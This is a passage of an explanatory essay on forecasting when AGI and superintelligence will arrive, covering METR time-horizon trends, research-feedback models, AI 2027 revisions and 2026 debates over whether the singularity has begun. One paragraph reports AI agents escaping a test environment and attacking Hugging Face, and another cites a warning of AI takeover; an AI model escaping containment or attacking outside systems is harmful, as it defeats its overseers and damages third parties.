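| **Panel 2, median** | **80%** | **50%** | **48%** |

Both panels contain the same probabilities in a different arrangement, and both have medians of 80% and 50%. Yet the median expert gives AGI a 24% chance by 2050 in one panel and 48% in the other. To find the real figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's two answers and then take the median. The experts' answers also don't make 2050 the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Even someone who answered 80% and 50% would put that year later, when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%.

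The superforecasters' earlier date is a little surprising, because they have been more sceptical about rapid acceleration, but the two results are compatible, since steady progress could also produce AGI by 2047. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI experts gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters gave 8%, or 18% if AI systems could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

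The institute reported in 2026 that recent results on benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems, suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Forecasts of next year's scores can be checked within a year, so they provide the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala thought was missing. The results are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but how much too late depends on whether higher scores bring AI proportionately closer to doing professional work. Experts who were wrong about the scores could still be right about when AI will do that work.

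## Forecasts from the measured progress of AI, 2020 to 2026

When Cotra made her forecast from biological anchors in 2020, AI systems could do very little useful work. Most forecasters now measure what AI systems can do, extend the trend until AI can do most of the work of AI research, and then use a model to estimate how much faster research will go.

Forecasting from measured progress requires a measure that stays useful for years, and most benchmarks don't. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that AI systems soon get nearly full marks on each new test, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Test scores are also a poor measure of usefulness. By 2018 language models had beaten people at a test of reading comprehension, but they were still useless for most tasks.

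### Measuring tasks by the time they take

In March 2025 METR proposed rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR's researchers collected 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, timed human experts doing them, and gave the same tasks to 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025. The tasks ranged from ones that took a person a few seconds, such as picking out a suspicious file, to ones that took about eight hours, such as making code for graphics chips run faster.

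The longer a task took people, the less often the models succeeded. For each model, METR fitted a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled person, and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the model succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) failed every task that takes a person more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had a horizon of 59 minutes.

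A 50% horizon is a weak indicator of reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The same curve implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which is hard to believe and shows that the curve is a poor guide far from 50% success.

METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but it didn't happen. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates, including one by the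 UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months.

By then METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the newest models reliably. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave its horizon as "at least 16 hours", adding that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but METR did not consider its June horizon figures robust. Longer tasks are expensive to make. To measure a horizon of a month, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend a month on each of many tasks.

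### From a horizon to a date

Forecasters can turn a horizon into a date as Moravec and Kurzweil did with computing power, by multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026.

| Target at 50% success | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
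| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |

In 2025 METR forecast a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, so even the slower column now gives an earlier date than METR did. The dates could be earlier still, because 16 hours was a lower limit. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the forecast dates later. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about one-eleventh as long at 80% reliability as at 50%, so reaching the same horizon at 80% takes another 3.4 doublings. If that ratio holds, AI will be able to do a month's work with 80% reliability at about the same time as it can do a year's work with 50% reliability.

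None of these dates is a forecast for superintelligence. METR compares AI with skilled professionals, but smarter-than-human intelligence has to surpass the best people. METR's tasks also come from a few technical fields and involve fewer ambiguous goals, strategic decisions and interactions with other people than most real work. An AI that could do a programming task that takes a person a year might still be a poor manager or biologist.

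Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people had misread METR's study as showing that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study revealed little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The warning still applies, but that evidence has mostly gone, because the time horizon doubled at least four times in the roughly thirteen months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview.

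The trend matters for forecasting a date mainly because AI research is largely programming and experiments. Systems that can do a month of such work might speed up research enough for progress to outpace the trend.

### What happens when AI does the research

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of this feedback for Open Philanthropy. It measures progress by effective computation, the computation used in training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. As effective computation rises, AI can do a larger share of all cognitive tasks, including those in AI research. Research then speeds up and investors spend more, which raises effective computation further. Davidson defined takeoff as the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, and he thought superintelligence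 would probably follow within another year.

The model's starting date was less reliable. Davidson relied on estimates like Cotra's for how much effective computation full automation takes. He and Cotra also assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, while later estimates were nearer 200%.

Whether the feedback produces an explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, and let $r$ be the number of times $S$ doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then amounts to twice as many researchers, and the growth rate of $S$ is

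$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

This is the equation behind von Foerster's doomsday, with $\varepsilon = 1 - 1/r$. Each doubling takes less time than the last if $r$ is above 1, and more time if $r$ is below 1. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took four months.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
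|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years |
| 1 | The same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1 year 1 month |

Davidson's later work at Forethought used a median of about 1.2 for $r$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. The calculation also leaves out two limits on progress. Experiments need chips, however many AI researchers there are, and software can't become more efficient forever.

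The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a more detailed model in December 2025. First AI learns to do all the coding. Then it acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, and an intelligence explosion may follow. The group defines its main milestones by what AI could replace:

- With an **Automated Coder**, the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
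- With a **Superhuman AI Researcher**, it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

The last of these is closest to what Vinge predicted. The other two can happen while AI is still worse than people at many other kinds of work.

The original model predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by assuming that it needed a certain time horizon. Its makers, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If each takes 10% less time than the last, starting at four months, the seven doublings needed to reach a working year take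 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A forecaster can hardly tell a 10% speed-up from noise in a few years of data.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, coding agents speed up AI research, an intelligence explosion begins in mid-2027, and superintelligence exists by about the end of that year.

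According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while he and his co-authors were writing the scenario, and the co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 as the scenario's date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year often comes before the median. For example, someone might give 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is in 2029.

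The December 2025 model gave later dates. The Japanese technology editor 一色 reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that its representative dates are May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and that it took more account of physical limits such as electricity, data centres and chips. Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own prediction was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

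News reports presented this as a delay of three or four years, but much of that gap came from comparing the most likely year in one forecast with the median of another. Kokotajlo's own date moved by about two years, from 2028 to "around 2030", although the first date was for the start of the intelligence explosion and it isn't clear that the second meant the same event. A two-year change is small compared with the uncertainty in an earlier run of the model with his settings, which gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2195.

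In February 2026 the authors graded their scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they found progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as expected, and that they now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. If progress continued at that pace, the intelligence explosion forecast for mid-2027 would happen in the second half of 2028.

The results behind the average varied widely. Second Thoughts noted that the average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's authors estimated that the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. AI companies' revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and the authors replied that it had since exceeded the prediction. The research speed-up matters most for an intelligence explosion because it drives the feedback, so on that evidence the scenario was doing worse than its overall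 grade suggested.

Forecasts soon moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasting model now used METR's revised horizons and data from newer AI models, and the authors cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change came from his judgement rather than the trend, and it alone brings the date forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

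The August update made the forecasts slightly shorter and added two methods that don't depend on time horizons. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, the preferred method, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the excess over 1. Suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today, the excess doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 17. The excess has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years. The forecaster doesn't have to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, but still has to guess what uplift it would provide.

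| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 in the scenario, 2028 as Kokotajlo's median |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| February 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

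The rows concern different events, so comparing them exaggerates some changes and obscures others. Even so, the group's forecasts moved later and then earlier by several years within twenty months.

### The report that changed the forecasts

The forecast of November 2026 was mostly a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found that a combined index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They thought AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI was the main cause.

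In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that doubled progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computation. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she used a range of two to three times.

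Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour, $L$, and computation for experiments, $C$. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally:

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto L^{1/2} C^{1/2}$$

With the same amount of computation, labour then has to increase fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. She concluded that AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If this effect continues to compound, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

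Cotra noted that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to her figure. Their estimate is weaker support than it looks, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Today's systems are far better, but people may be no better at judging how much AI speeds them up.

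The formula also assumes that labour can substitute for computation at a fixed rate. If experiments limit progress more than the formula assumes, ten times as much labour speeds up algorithmic progress by much less than it predicts, and further increases in labour add little. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of them.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. This was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. They used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

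| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed-up each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simplified model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
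| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

At the time, all the authors thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows research down substantially.

The research-taste extrapolation reaches 2027 if the recent pace continues without further acceleration, so that date doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But the recent pace is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if it were truly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If it were only 1.3 times, the case for 2027 would be very weak.

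Most of the methods use data from the same company over the same year, so they also support each other less than that many independent methods would. The date of February 2027 is the least convincing. When an observation falls in the least likely 4% of outcomes under a model, the model may be wrong, and selecting the runs that match the observation doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues evidently saw this problem. They added the condition that the speed-up had been only 1.2 in May, which gave later dates, and they listed possible reasons why the model had failed.

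### Views in autumn 2026

Others were already giving similar dates. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV summit in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, or between October 2027 and April 2028. He called AI's abilities "spiky", saying it was already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still fell short in aspects of common sense. This makes his date hard to interpret, because a system can improve greatly at what it already does well while remaining weak elsewhere.

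After METR's report, some people who had expected a longer wait changed their minds. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told Defense One's military readers that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He was warning of a disaster, which a system might cause without surpassing the best people at everything.

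The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more moderate, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he had argued that the report should have surprised people less, because AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least a factor of 1.5.

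According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the most alarming predictions are still outliers. Most people in the small community worried about such risks think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. The magazine quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants much more evidence to be public.

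Some critics expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January revision, attributed the fast recent doublings to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. When this used a small part of a company's computation, the company could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore forecast a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, though it still gave a median of about three years to AGI.

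The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord also expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He argues that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and that both quickly become expensive. He thinks the evidence can't determine the date, so he doesn't confidently predict a late one and thinks people should plan for a wide range of years.

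Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because predicting text doesn't teach them how the physical world works. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data. If he is right, the trend in time horizons will level off before AI becomes generally smarter than people. But language models might still automate enough AI research to find the approach he thinks is missing, so his objection rules out an early date only if they also lack something that research requires.

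The Independent reports that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, compared AI 2027 to a Netflix thriller and called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He has long argued that language models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons somewhat supports this view, although both horizons have been growing. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also disagreed with the scenario's dates but considered it an open question how far away the systems it describes are.

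The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd judged his own March 2025 forecast too slow.

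This is good evidence that company leaders don't always exaggerate, but it comes from a single period, and when progress is fast, everyone who predicted fast progress looks skilful. Also, Todd's rule covers predictions a few months ahead, while a forecast of superintelligence involves capabilities that no system has yet shown.

### What a slowdown does to the dates

Nearly all these models assume that companies do research as fast as they can, which became questionable in 2026. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier ...", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer, and said in September that it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

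On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that he made the call while METR was still investigating his company. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, so support for a slowdown had not yet slowed its own development much.

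How much a slowdown delays a forecast date depends on which companies slow down. Suppose someone forecasts in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in September 2027. If every company halves its pace from January 2027, the remaining eight months of progress take sixteen, and the date moves to May 2028. If only the leading company stops, and a rival three months behind continues at full speed, the delay is about three months.

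A pause in releases has even less effect, because a company can delay a model's release without delaying its creation. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the model already existed. The systems behind Anthropic's speed-up were also unreleased. The first smarter-than-human intelligence could therefore exist for months before the public hears of it.

A long pause in training may also delay the date by less than the length of the pause. If companies keep building data centres during a two-year pause, they will have far more computing power when training resumes, and progress may be unusually fast. An agreement that also limits chips would avoid this, but it would be harder to negotiate.

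In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China jointly pause frontier research. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years and expresses doubt that world leaders would cooperate so well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan a wish list, so the year in its title is not a new forecast. The plan starts from a world much like that of AI 2027, heading for an intelligence explosion within a few years. The group can therefore expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 while recommending that they come much later.

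A forecast can also affect its own accuracy. Lifland and colleagues used their November dates to argue for an urgent pause. If governments agree to one and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will look wrong even though its condition, that there be no "substantial" slowdown, was not met. They can fairly make that defence, but it would be more convincing if they had defined "substantial" in advance. A two-week pause at one company presumably doesn't count and a two-year international one does, but cases in between are open to dispute.

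## How one would know that it has happened

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity had arrived or was beginning. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in March that he believed AGI had effectively been achieved. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". On 22 July Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Three days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

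Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that these four statements describe different positions. Hassabis thought the event was still ahead. Huang was talking about AGI, and he later dismissed talk of a singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In a 2025 essay, Altman had described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps people build better AI, and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. If he still meant that in July, he was claiming that a process had started, which is a much weaker claim than that a superhuman mind exists.

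Musk's evidence that AI had reached the singularity was that AI systems had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Earlier in July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, because engineers routinely build test environments that programs can't escape. He seems right, since a program doesn't have to be smarter than people to get through a weak barrier. Gary Marcus called the idea that AI had passed the singularity "laughable" and complained that the executives had not defined their terms.

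Musk had better evidence in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports.

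Outsiders could check this claim because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked all 17 million lines in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several other programs checked the proof itself.

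*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics he had not fully mastered. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the result. So a machine, with some human direction, had done what the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. But Deep Blue had beaten the best chess player in 1997 and could do nothing else. Mathematics is much broader than chess, but it is unusual in that a computer can check the answers.

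### Uneven abilities

Yann LeCun replied to Musk that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He said that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

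LeCun's examples count against Musk only if superintelligence includes physical skill. Vinge's event requires a mind that surpasses the best humans at intellectual work, and such a mind might still be unable to control a robot hand. AI systems' weaknesses in intellectual work are a better objection. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that AI systems were very good at coding and proofs but not at commonsense reasoning. Nick Bostrom said that current systems don't keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A week after the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI systems were "remarkably bad" at writing, and the following week, in *AI #197*, judged that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many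 ways.

Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on the software used with it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the solver has to work out the rules by experiment. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 30.2% on 24 July. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

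AI arguably matched people on this test in September 2026, if the model and its software count as one system. The foundation uses the lower score, which compares models on equal terms, and by that score AI had not matched people yet. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which is sensible, because people can solve the puzzles without being unusually intelligent. Failing such a test is good evidence that a system is not yet as general as a person, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is.

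Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think it is a mistake to compare human and machine intelligence, because there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are both climbing. A forecaster can accept this and still define a date by requiring AI to surpass people in a certain share of fields, but the date then depends heavily on the share chosen. Suppose AI surpasses the best people in ten equally important fields in these invented years: 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035, 2038 and 2046. Requiring half the fields gives a date of 2029, while requiring all ten gives 2046.

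| AI has to surpass the best people in | Date |
|---|---|
| At least one field | 2025 |
| Half the fields | 2029 |
| Nine fields out of ten | 2038 |
| Every field | 2046 |

Two people could agree on every fact about these machines and still date the event 21 years apart. If AI improved evenly across fields, the four dates would be the same. Uneven progress also makes the day hard to notice, because people will have been used to superhuman machines for more than a decade by the time AI surpasses them in the ninth field.

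### Writing the conditions down in advance

The usual remedy is to write resolution criteria before the event, but many forecasters still don't. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the nine predictions in this year's *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last one is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he didn't define AGI, so Lee asks how anyone could grade this one.

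The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions with much more detailed conditions. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things.

| Condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Probably achievable, but nobody has held the contest since 2019 |
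| Score 90% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to | The best language models reached about this level in 2023 |
| Match the top quarter of students in the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers | GPT-4 scored higher than this in 2023, but had almost certainly trained on more papers |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | A specialised program did it years ago with far more practice |

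None of these looks hard for a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. The obstacles are mostly practical. Companies train their models on much of the internet, which includes many exam papers, and they have little reason to train a model without them. So the answer to the question depends partly on when somebody bothers to hold the right demonstration, which may be years after the ability first exists.

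The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has four conditions:

1. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to expose it.
2. It must be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from ordinary instructions.
3. It must average 90% on the MMLU exam and score at least 75% in every subject.
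4. It must solve 90% of a set of programming problems from job interviews at the first attempt.

The Turing test measures imitation as well as intelligence. A system that solves a hard problem in two seconds reveals that it is a machine, so to pass, it has to hide what it can do. Seth called the Turing test "a test of human gullibility", although two hours of hostile questioning should make it a better test of intelligence.

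The Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to assemble a model Ferrari, a task that has little to do with intellectual work. If robots improve slowly, a machine could surpass every scientist and the question would still be unresolved.

The exam condition is flawed because some of its questions contain errors. AI systems reached an average of 90% in about 2024, but *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A system that knows virology loses marks where the official answer is wrong, so it might miss the required 75% by answering correctly. The programming condition is probably the easiest for current systems, which write far longer programs than it requires.

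People might also remain unconvinced even if a system meets the conditions. In the Manifold prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the harder question will be too limited to deserve the name AGI, but there were only seven traders and they were betting play money. The conditions can therefore be too strict, because a system could fail on the model car, and too lenient, because another could pass without being able to learn from experience.

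In late October 2025, the median forecast of Metaculus users for the harder question was June 2033, with half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. In a copy that Longterm Wiki saved the following March, the median was September 2032.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
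| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The median for weakly general AI was two years away in both December 2024 and July 2026. For the harder question, the median moved more than three years later during 2025 and then hardly changed. This is surprising because AI improved quickly over this period. Forecasters may have expected even faster progress, or they may have noticed how awkward the questions' conditions are. The medians alone don't show which explanation is right. The July figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic, so they are poor evidence of what forecasters think at the end of the year.

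A panel of experts can avoid some of these problems by judging the system as a whole. Experts can ignore a faulty exam question and consider weaknesses that nobody foresaw in 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on whether most of its panel agree that AGI exists. The institute's definition of AGI includes a limit on cost, which Lee gives as five times that of a human worker.

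A panel of experts would date the event by when its members agreed that it had happened, which may be years later. In October's Cybernews poll, about 22% of researchers thought AGI already existed. If that share rose by seven percentage points a year, a majority would agree in 2030, though a fifth of the field would have thought so since 2026. Experts may also raise their standards as machines improve, as people did with the Turing test. Some of the people who work most closely on AI still think AGI is in the future. Inc. Russia reports that in November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a series of scientific results that included the Riemann proof.

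### Whether self-improvement has begun

An intelligence explosion should speed up progress in AI research, and in principle this can be measured without defining intelligence. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. But in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

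These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. In practice AI also speeds up tasks that people lead, and the September system card estimated a total speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's November report, which found that progress at Anthropic had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, need not contradict the system card. METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, on these figures AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling. The same calculation with METR's statistical range for the whole acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4.

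METR also gave reasons to doubt its own measure. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI may be improving unusually fast on those. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster, and promised a separate report from Anthropic.

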